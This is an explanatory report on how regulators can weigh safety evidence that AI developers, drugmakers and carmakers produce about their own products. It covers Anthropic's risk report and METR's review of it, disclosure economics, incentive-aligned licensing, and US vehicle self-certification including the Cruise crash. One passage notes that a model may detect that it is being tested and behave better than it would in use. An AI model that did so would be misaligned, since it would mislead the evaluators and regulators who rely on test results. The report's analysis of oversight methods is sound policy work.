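# Safety Evidence Produced by AI Developers and How Regulators Should Weigh It

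## What is self-generated safety evidence, and what can a regulator do with it?

Self-generated safety evidence consists of the tests, data and arguments about a product's safety that its developer designed, ran or paid for. The developer, which drug regulators call the sponsor, is the company that makes the product and wants it on the market. Regulators of cars, medicines and, more recently, frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) base much of their judgement on this evidence, and they often have little else when a product is new.

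In its *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, examined its own models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including sabotage by an AI model and help with making biological weapons. It rated each risk low or very low and concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test". Developers also send such conclusions to governments. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months, according to the rule quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Anthropic meets its Californian duties through a separate compliance framework and describes the policy behind the February report as voluntary. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI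 Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), commit to deciding whether their own model's risks are acceptable. They must then give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification before the model goes on the market.

### Why regulators depend on developers

AI developers use some models internally before release, and others without ever releasing them. Outsiders see so little of this use that regular reports from developers "may be one of the few mechanisms available" for catching its risks, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

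The same companies have much of the expertise. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes what it might take to find out whether a language model would help a biology novice engineer a dangerous pathogen. Testers might need questions from specialists, prompting strategies that draw out what the model can do, attempts to get round its safeguards, and perhaps classified data on existing pathogens. AI companies stand to gain most from advanced models, so there is a fair argument that they should pay for most of this work. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that argument but are warier of having the companies do the testing, because a company that develops, runs or interprets a test of its own product has a conflict of interest, above all when a regulator will use the result.

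*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the technical knowledge. The law also empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. Part of its purpose is to produce evidence that nobody yet has. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to harm.

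### How evidence can mislead without a lie

In its February report, Anthropic assessed the risk that AI models might take over research and development, in AI or another field, and accelerate it dangerously. It judged this risk very low. Its models had already reached the top of most of its tests for such abilities. It therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its own staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, stand in for an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is an unusually detailed outside examination of this argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to some unpublished material. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this.

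A developer's choice of what to test can limit what its safety evidence shows. A carmaker that runs only head-on crash tests may report every result truthfully and still tell the regulator nothing about side impacts. Anthropic asked whether its model could fully automate research. METR objected that a model might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans set the overall direction, and that this alone could speed up AI progress enough to create the same danger. An honest "no" to Anthropic's question would leave that possibility open. Anthropic had also treated automation of AI research as an early sign of automation in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

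The design of a test can also bias its result. The most reassuring answer on the survey form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box, so sixteen such ticks could not show that the chance was very low. Respondents were also told on the form that the survey was a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and the heading of the crucial question mentioned capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered these framings a minor problem, though they push answers in one direction. It had a more basic doubt about surveying staff at all, because its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately.

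Selective reporting means running several tests or analyses and submitting only the favourable ones. Suppose an unsafe product has a 5% chance of passing a certain test by luck. If the developer runs the test once and reports the outcome, a pass is good evidence. If it runs the test ten times and files only the best result, the chance of having a pass to report is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the regulator cannot tell from the filing which of the two happened. A milder form of the same fault is to check unfavourable results more closely than favourable ones. Five of Anthropic's 16 respondents at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Some of the five may well have misread the question. But any respondent who misread it in the reassuring direction got no such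 message, so the follow-up could correct only errors that overstated the risk. METR, which saw summaries of these exchanges, found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It did establish that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the published claim.

The developer also interprets the test results. A company that wants to sell the model judges whether "our staff think this unlikely" justifies saying "the risk of catastrophe is very low". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody obliges them to disclose these as decisions. The EU code goes some way towards requiring this disclosure. Each signatory still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must define and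 justify them, include a safety margin, and describe the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

People who want a product released can commit all four of these faults and still believe what they write.

Falsification requires deliberate deception, in which the developer invents results, alters them, or reports tests it never ran. The Japanese airbag maker Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in a US court in 2017 after giving carmakers false test data on its inflators. Falsification appears to be the rarest of the five, though undetected cases aren't counted. It also calls for a different defence, because a careful reader can spot a badly designed survey from the questionnaire, but detecting well-made false data requires inspecting the original records or repeating the test.

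### What an authority can do with a submission

A regulator that receives a developer's evidence has roughly six options, which it can combine. The options differ in cost and in which of the five faults they can expose.

| Response | What the authority does | What it can expose | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reads the submission and relies on it | Gaps and contradictions on the page | Nearly everything |
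| Audit | Inspects the records, methods and reasoning behind it | Unreported tests, weak design, conclusions that outrun the results | That the records are genuine and complete |
| Reanalyse | Works through the raw data itself | Slanted analysis and interpretation | How the developer chose and ran the test |
| Repeat | Runs the developer's test again | Invented or lucky results, mistakes in execution | That the test asks the right question |
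| Commission its own test | Chooses the question and the method | Poor choice and design by the developer | That the sample matches the product on sale |
| Wait and punish | Lets the product be sold and acts if harm appears | Harms that people notice and can trace to the product | The safety of users in the meantime |

Repeating the Anthropic survey would have done little, because the same 16 people would probably have ticked the same boxes. Repeating a test is worthwhile when the doubt is about how it was carried out. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier AI companies, outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find subtle problems, such as errors in implementing the procedure, scoring methods with hidden biases, or results that shift when a prompt is slightly reworded. A review of methods on paper would miss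 mistakes that appear only when the test runs. However, rerunning tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and a frontier model may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

Established systems of product regulation combine these responses in different ways, and they differ most in what must happen before the first sale. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, sells it without prior approval, and faces checks afterwards. The United States regulates new cars this way. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and the authority runs its own tests and imposes any penalties later. In Germany, a new car needs type approval before it can go on sale. An authority approves a sample of the model based on tests that a designated body other than the manufacturer carried out or witnessed.

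Premarket approval sets the highest barrier. A company may not sell a new prescription drug until the regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved the drug, and the review can include an audit or a reanalysis of the data. But the company normally still runs or pays for the trials, so a strict approval requirement does not guarantee that the evidence comes from an independent source.

Europe's rules for general-purpose AI are closest to self-certification, but they also give regulators stronger powers to intervene. A developer may release a model once it has itself judged the risks acceptable. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections (Martino Lena). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect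 AI models, block market access*). The AI Office began with one of the lighter measures, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

### Who ran the test, and who can check it

Critics of self-generated evidence say that companies are "grading their own homework". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the phrase in *Frontier AI Auditing* and add that the approach has a chequered record in many industries. They also say that outsiders can rarely tell from what AI companies publish exactly how a test was run, whether its conclusions hold more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They think publishing more would not fully fix this, because some of the missing details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

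The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. The Forum represents the firms under examination, but Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, also say that the supply of auditors has to grow quickly. Some facts, including unflattering ones, would be unlikely to come to light without the developer. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the same company report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend)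 from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The companies' argument is strongest for questions about the product and weaker for questions about the hazard. A developer knows how it trained its model but may know less than a government laboratory about pathogens or nuclear material. The Forum concedes that outside assessment may help most in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers can lack data and expertise.

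Both sides are arguing mainly about who ran the test. A regulator also needs to ask whether anyone else can verify the result. Thurnherr and colleagues write that the danger from a company's conflict of interest depends partly on whether outside verification is feasible. A developer that knows a regulator can inspect its records has less to gain from slanting them, and the regulator has a way to find out if it did.

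A regulator can check some developer evidence fairly well. The EU code requires signatories to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the Office asks. Five samples cannot confirm a success rate, but they show what the test involved and how the model behaved, and the Office's right to demand more makes it riskier for a developer to misdescribe the rest. By contrast, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results that Anthropic reported for two of its 2026 models, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Some depend on the company's internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. The figures may be accurate, but a regulator with only the published document could not verify them.

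Evidence from outside evaluators is not always checkable either. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review. It did not use the veto and redacted nothing, but METR wants future agreements to let the company redact material without being able to block publication. When a developer holds such a veto, readers see only the reviews it has allowed to appear, which is another form of selective reporting. Evaluators who depend on AI companies for their income also have a conflict of interest.

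Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" based on how thoroughly an auditor can check a company's claims. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but could rule out deception serious enough to matter at the highest. They place the best current practice in AI at the first level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judge the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

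## When can a regulator learn the truth from an interested party?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that, under two conditions, a buyer can learn everything a seller knows about its product, even if the seller wants only to look good. The seller must be able to prove its claims, and the buyer must treat silence as bad news. The argument applies equally well to a developer and a regulator.

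### Why silence can give a developer away

Suppose developers' systems have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each developer knows its own score and can either prove it at no cost or keep quiet, but it cannot forge a score.

If every developer kept quiet, the regulator could only assume the average, 50, for all of them. Every developer above 50 would therefore gain by proving its score. Once they have all done so, the regulator knows that the silent developers score between 0 and 50 and assumes 25. Those between 25 and 50 now want to disclose as well, which lowers the assumption about the rest to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from disclosing. The regulator doesn't need the power to compel disclosure if it is ready to assume the worst about developers that stay silent.

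*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews decades of work on this result and lists its assumptions: sellers know their own quality completely, disclosure is free, quality runs along a single scale, and the audience knows how quality is distributed and draws the right conclusion from silence. Real markets often violate these conditions. Restaurants, for example, have usually not displayed their hygiene reports until a law required it. No cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its brand was less harmful, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes.

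Disclosure by AI developers does not seem to be unravelling either. *Silent Revision* (2026) notes that transparency improved at first and then declined on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their models. If disclosure were unravelling, each developer's disclosures should have put more pressure on those still silent.

### What keeps bad news hidden

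One obstacle is that disclosure may harm the developer, perhaps by revealing trade secrets. Suppose that this harm is equivalent to losing 10 points for each developer in the illustration. A developer that scores 20 then nets 10 by disclosing. If every developer below 20 stays silent, the regulator assumes that a silent developer scores 10, so the developer at 20 gains nothing by disclosing and those below it would lose. The regulator therefore cannot distinguish between developers in the bottom fifth, even if one scores 2 and another scores 18.

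Uncertainty about what evidence exists has a similar effect. Suppose again that disclosure is free, but that one developer in ten never ran the test and cannot prove that it didn't. The regulator can no longer assume that a silent developer is hiding a bad result, because some silent developers have no result to disclose. Developers with bad results can therefore pass as untested, and everyone who scores below about 24 does so. If half of all developers have no results, the cut-off rises to about 41.

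Theorists long treated these two obstacles separately. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine them by assuming that each sender has its own cost of disclosure, which the audience cannot see. If the cost is the same for everyone, their model reduces to the first case. If it is either zero or infinite, the model reduces to the second, since a developer without evidence stays silent just as one with an infinite cost would. They find that full disclosure can persist despite these costs, as long as no sender's cost exceeds the value of what it would reveal. But when an outcome with some concealment is also possible, they argue that senders would plausibly settle on it, because the audience then judges silence less harshly.

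Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted the model to company managers' forecasts of their firms' earnings. Many managers had volunteered bad news. Older models with a fixed disclosure cost rule this out, but it makes sense if the cost differs between firms. In their model, lower costs lead to more disclosure, and a penalty for silence works like a negative cost. A regulator could therefore get developers to disclose more by offering a confidential channel for sensitive results or by fining those that withhold them.

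The audience may also not be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold a piece of information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting when senders withheld information, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses about it. Regulators of a new technology get little such feedback, particularly on risks of rare disasters.

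Unverifiable claims are a bigger problem than any of these obstacles. If nobody can check the claim "our model is safe", the worst developer can make it as easily as the best, so a regulator learns nothing from it, even if the law requires developers to make it.

Even a duty to disclose verifiable results can backfire. Dranove and Jin explain that when it is costly to find out how good a product is, a firm that must publish whatever it finds may choose to investigate less. They give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. A regulator that wants the results therefore has to require testing as well as disclosure.

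### How much a reported pass is worth

In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lower projected lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the customer doesn't know how many other comparisons the salesman chose not to show.

The harm from this ignorance can be calculated. Suppose 80% of safe AI systems pass a test and 5% of unsafe ones pass it by luck. A pass is 80/5 = 16 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives the new odds. A regulator that began with even odds would move to 16 to 1, or a 94% probability that the system is safe.

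Suppose the developer runs five independent tests of this kind and reports one that it passed. A safe system almost always passes at least one of the five. An unsafe system does so about 23% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for having a pass to report is only about 4.4.

| Tests run, with one pass reported | Chance that a safe system yields a pass | Chance that an unsafe system does | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety, from even odds | Probability of safety, from a prior of 20% |
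|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 94% | 80% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 23% | 4.4 | 82% | 52% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 71% | 38% |

The missing results could matter far more than the table suggests. If the developer had filed all five results, and they were one pass and four failures, the likelihood ratio would be 16 × (0.20/0.95)⁴, or about 1/32. Starting from even odds, the regulator would then put the probability of safety at 3%, compared with 82% when it sees only the pass.

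This also hurts honest developers. If the regulator cannot tell whether a company ran one test or ten, and thinks the two equally likely, the likelihood ratio of a reported pass is about 4, even if the company ran the test once and reported what it found. Such a company has good reason to want to prove how many tests it ran, and it can do so through preregistration, which means filing the test plan before the results are known.

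The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Five runs of nearly the same test would tend to pass or fail together, so a developer would gain less by choosing among them than among tests with different questions, prompts or scoring methods. Selective reporting of this kind is one suspected reason why company-funded drug trials tend to have more favourable results than other trials.

### When it pays to submit a bad product

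The regulator's standard of proof also affects who applies, though the discussion so far has taken the set of applicants as given. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) treats the regulator as a principal who sets the rules and the company as an agent who knows whether its product works and applies only if it expects a profit.

In their example, a drug trial costs $10 million. A useless drug has a 5% chance of approval and an effective one has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of a useless drug can expect only $5 million from the trial. It would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial, and every approved drug works.

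If approval is worth $1 billion, a useless drug with a 5% chance of approval returns $50 million on average. Seeking approval costs $10 million, so the average gain is $40 million, and makers of useless drugs now apply. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, the regulator would on average approve one useless drug (20 × 5%) for every 0.8 effective ones, so 56% of approved drugs would be useless. The statistical test is the same as before, and only the value of approval has changed. If the regulator tightens the test until a useless drug has a 0.5% chance of approval, the average return falls to $5 million, which is less than the $10 million cost, and makers of useless drugs again stop applying.

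A company that knows its product is bad won't run the trial if the false approval rate is below the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. With a trial cost of 10 and an approval value of 1,000, that threshold is 1%.

Bates and colleagues applied this to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) evidence standards. They assumed that final-stage trials cost $50 million and calculated what a company could expect to make by submitting a placebo.

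| Standard of evidence | Chance that a placebo is approved | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Two trials, of which either may succeed | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

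The last row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The table leaves out the legal and reputational risks of knowingly submitting a placebo, so it probably overstates the incentive to bluff. It still shows that a very lucrative product can require a stricter standard than an ordinary one.

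### E-values and contracts that deter bluffing

A regulator could also adjust the reward to the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues imagine licences that cap a company's earnings at an amount that depends on the trial's results. They call the arrangement "incentive-aligned" if a company with a bad product cannot expect any licence on offer to be worth more than the cost of the trial.

This condition matches a statistical tool called the e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative number, calculated from data, whose average is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the product is bad. One can think of an e-value as the payout on a one-dollar bet against that hypothesis. If the product is bad, the bet makes no money on average, so a large payout is evidence that the product is good.

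The likelihood ratio from the illustrative AI test is an e-value, meaning that its average for an unsafe system is at most 1. The ratio is 16 after a pass and about 0.21 after a failure, so the average is 5% × 16 + 95% × 0.21, which is 1. If the developer runs five tests and files the best result as though it were the only one, the average for an unsafe system rises to about 3.8, and the reported ratio is no longer an e-value.

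Bates and colleagues prove that a contract is incentive-aligned exactly when each licence, divided by the cost of the trial, is an e-value. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and an unsafe product has a 5% chance of passing. The regulator could let a company earn up to $200 million if its product passes and nothing if it fails. An unsafe product would then earn $10 million on average, just enough to cover the trial, while a safe product with an 80% chance of passing would earn $160 million on average.

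They also prove that these are the best contracts for a regulator guarding against the worst possible mix of applicants. If nearly all applicants might be bad, any rule that lets bad ones profit will eventually do more harm than good. The FDA does not cap drug profits, so it would have to rely on its standard of evidence to keep bad applicants out.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) relaxes some of the earlier assumptions by letting the company choose how large a trial to run as well as whether to apply. A company whose product is worse than the existing alternative does best with the smallest trial allowed, because luck affects small trials most, so requiring a minimum trial size helps guard against such products. Hossain and colleagues also consider the good products that a strict standard keeps off the market, a loss that matters most for medicines with low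 expected revenue. Using data on approvals in three major drug categories, they found that the usual 5% threshold fits the median revenue in those markets well.

A company can also watch its results come in and stop when they look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts that remain safe no matter when the company stops. The contracts use e-processes, which are running totals of evidence that are e-values at any stopping point. A bad product has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching an evidence level of 10, and at most a one in a hundred chance of ever reaching 100.

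The regulator can therefore reward milestones. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator could grant rights worth $50 million at level 10 and a further $500 million at level 100. The expected gain from a bad product is at most $5 million at each milestone, so the two together at most repay the entry cost. Chugg and colleagues have in mind staged drug approvals, in which a regulator widens a product's authorisation as data arrive.

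Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to AI in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. They ask when a regulator that sees only a model's outputs could deter every provider that breaks a rule without driving away any that comply. They find that this is possible only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires a model's error rate to be below 15% for women and below 15% for men. One model errs on 5% of women and 20% of men, and another does the reverse, so both break the rule. A provider that sends each user to one of the two with equal probability has an error rate of 12.5% for each group and complies, without having improved either model. Checklists in which a model must meet every criterion usually have this weakness. A regulator can prevent this by also banning the mixtures, but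 it would then turn away some providers that do comply. Singh and colleagues offer their condition as a check that rule-makers can run on a draft, but they don't show that any existing AI law would pass.

### How likely must detection be?

These contracts assume that the data are genuine. To deter a developer from misreporting them, an authority needs some chance of catching it and a penalty when it does. If a successful deception brings a gain, and a developer that is caught loses this gain and pays a penalty as well, deception doesn't pay when

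probability of detection ≥ gain / (gain + penalty).

Suppose a misleading report would be worth €1 billion to a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI, 3% of turnover, would be €600 million. If a developer that is caught loses the €1 billion and also pays the fine, the authority would need to detect at least 62.5% of such deceptions (1,000/1,600) to deter it. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be €9 billion. This probability covers every step of enforcement, so an authority that audits a fifth of reports and spots half the false ones it audits has a 10% chance of detection.

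The formula assumes that the authority catches the deception before the developer profits from it. If the developer keeps the €1 billion and only pays the fine, the probability of detection needed to deter it becomes the gain divided by the penalty. With a €600 million fine, this probability is more than 100%, so even certain detection would not deter the developer. Early checks, or the power to confiscate profits, can therefore deter deception more effectively than a somewhat larger fine.

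Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, add the cost of preparing a report. If an honest report costs more to produce than a misleading one, the saving is a further reason to mislead, and the required probability rises. (Their published inequality has this term reversed, but their stated payoffs imply the result given here.) They also simulated a trader seeking approval from a risk manager, using the language model GPT-4.1 for both roles. When the trader could submit only its proposal, the risk manager rejected most borderline proposals, even though they complied with the rules. When the trader attached specific claims that the risk manager could check, approvals recovered and few bad proposals were approved. Bad approvals stayed low at all audit rates, so the experiment is better evidence for requiring checkable claims than for the deterrent effect of audits.

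### Where the models fit AI poorly

Most of these results assume that the developer knows how good its product is, but AI developers often don't. Anthropic, for example, surveyed 16 employees about what its model could do because the company itself was unsure. Penalties can deter a developer from lying about dangers it knows of, but it can't report dangers it hasn't discovered.

A costly test also screens less well when companies are unsure whether their products work. In the $100 million version of the drug example, a company that is certain its drug is useless does not apply. A company that thinks there is a 90% chance its drug is useless does apply, because it has a 12.5% chance of approval and an expected gain of $2.5 million. If its estimate is right, 36% of approvals for companies like it will be for useless drugs.

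In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) study companies that have beliefs about their product but do not know the truth. They show that a regulator can still learn something from a company's decision to apply, because a company that spends money on a trial must think its chances are good enough to justify the cost. From this they derive a limit on the share of approvals that are mistaken. The limit depends on the companies' beliefs being sound, because an overconfident developer will pay for a trial as readily as one with a good product.

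Regulators also lack a test with known error rates. In a drug trial, researchers assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random, which lets them calculate how often a useless drug would appear to work by chance. No comparable procedure gives the rate at which dangerous AI systems pass a safety test. Researchers can plant faults in a model and count how many the test catches, but faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

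*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that game-theoretic models of evaluation can mislead practitioners who take them at face value, because any one model may omit something important. It recommends using them to find weaknesses in a developer's argument that its tests show a system is safe. One obvious possible weakness is the false pass rate. If 40% of unsafe systems would pass the illustrative test, instead of the assumed 5%, a single honestly reported pass has a likelihood ratio of 2, which is weaker evidence than the best of ten results on the test as first described. At that rate, the $200 million licence that was meant to make an unsafe product unprofitable would give its developer $70 million on average.

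## How does vehicle self-certification work, and what does it leave unchecked?

The United States has let carmakers certify their own vehicles since the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Before then, the states regulated vehicle equipment, as Owens (2025) explains in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes and enforces the federal safety standards.

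### From standard to showroom

The Act requires every federal standard (FMVSS) to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. A standard usually sets a level of performance and describes how NHTSA will measure it. In one side-impact test, a car carrying a crash-test dummy strikes a pole, and a head-injury score calculated from the dummy's instruments must not exceed 1,000. A federal appeals court ruled in 1972 that measurements, not opinion, must determine whether a vehicle complies.

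Once the maker is satisfied that a vehicle meets all applicable standards, it attaches a label certifying this and takes legal responsibility for the claim. It doesn't have to run the official tests first. NHTSA (2020) confirmed in a legal notice that the test procedures bind the agency, not the maker. They set out for the industry how NHTSA will measure a car if it checks one.

The maker must exercise "reasonable care". It may not issue a certificate if a reasonably careful company would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. Following the official test procedure is the simplest way to meet this duty, but a maker can also rely on a modified test, a computer simulation or an engineering analysis. NHTSA may expect less of a small maker than of a large one. In 1971 it noted that makers normally test under conditions slightly harder than the standard requires, which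 leaves a margin for error.

Makers don't have to submit this evidence for approval before they sell the car. If NHTSA later has doubts, it can ask for the basis of the certification, including the maker's test methods and results. A maker that took reasonable care can avoid a fine even if the car turns out not to comply, but it must still stop selling the car, tell the owners and fix the fault for free.

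### How NHTSA checks afterwards

NHTSA buys new cars that their makers have already certified and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a car fails and its maker can't rebut the result, NHTSA seeks a recall. Most makers agree to one without a formal order.

NHTSA's compliance testing is a strong check because it hardly depends on the maker's evidence. NHTSA writes the test, chooses the car and hires the laboratory. A maker that slants its own crash tests gains little if the car then fails NHTSA's. However, NHTSA doesn't test every model against every standard, so it never checks some certifications this way.

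NHTSA can also act against safety defects in any part of a vehicle, including parts that no standard covers. This power depends more on what the maker reveals. General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position on the road, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. A crash test run with the ignition on would not expose that fault. Some GM employees knew of problems with the switch for about a decade before the company began recalling the cars in 2014. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

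NHTSA fined GM $35 million, then the legal maximum for a related series of violations. Congress raised the limit to $105 million in 2015, and it has since risen with inflation to about $139 million. A company can owe more if it commits several series of violations. In 2024 Ford agreed to a penalty of up to $165 million, after NHTSA found it had been too slow to recall cars with faulty rear-view cameras and had given the agency incomplete recall information.

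### No standard for how software drives

The federal standards cover brakes, airbags, lights and much else, but Owens points out that none covers the performance of an automated driving system. The maker of a robotaxi must certify that its brakes can stop the car within a set distance, but not that the software will apply them when a child steps into the road.

This gap exists partly because the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles while the states have licensed drivers, and an automated car is both vehicle and driver. Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) notes that the standards are mainly written for cars with human drivers. It also finds no standard way to evaluate the safety of systems between Level 2, where a person must constantly supervise the car, and Level 4, where the car drives itself under set conditions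 without a human backup. A company can therefore add automated driving software to an ordinary, compliant car without first giving NHTSA evidence that the software drives safely.

NHTSA may be unable to run its own tests on cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Its test of electronic stability control, for example, uses a machine that turns the steering wheel. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a maker could not certify a car if the agency had no way to verify that the car complied. In its 2020 notice, NHTSA withdrew that position, arguing that it had no basis in the Act and held back new designs.

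Under the notice, a maker can certify the stability control of a car without a steering wheel by, for example, using a simulation to show that it performs as well as the standard requires. NHTSA could check this by running part of its own test, repeating the maker's test or examining the maker's documents. The last two checks start from the maker's work, so NHTSA relies most on the maker's evidence for the newest designs, where it has the least experience judging such evidence.

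A maker can't use this route if the standard requires the missing part. The brake standard requires a foot control, so a car without a brake pedal needs an exemption. The main type of exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year and normally lasts two years. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, won federal approval in the summer of 2026. The technology blog Techdirt reports that by September NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla had broken safety standards by deploying its Cybercab in Austin, and that Tesla had declined to go through the exemption process.

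The Transportation Department has since proposed dropping one of these requirements, the brake pedal, for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending the steering-wheel requirement too (Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026)). These changes would make driverless cars easier to certify but would add no evidence about how they drive. The administration is also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)), which could begin to fill that gap.

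### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

NHTSA has no driving standard for automated cars, so it learns much of what it knows about them from their crashes. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order gave them one day to report the most serious crashes until a 2025 amendment extended this to five days. NHTSA publishes much of the data, but the company involved writes the report and usually holds the best video and sensor records of the crash.

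On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the crash for a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise officials met NHTSA and California regulators the next day. By then, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud at those meetings. The staff had planned to rely on a video to show it, but connection problems probably stopped some regulators from seeing the whole video. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

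Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. Most of what Cruise first reported was accurate, but it described the first impact, for which another driver was largely responsible, and omitted the part in which its own software had failed.

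California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise soon halted its driverless cars across the country. Cruise also recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in a criminal case and $112,500 to another Californian regulator.

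These payments total about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so fines of this size could not deter a company that expected to gain much by hiding a crash. Losing its permits did Cruise far more harm. California could suspend them because it requires companies to get permission before putting driverless cars on the state's roads, whereas NHTSA had issued no permit to withdraw. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

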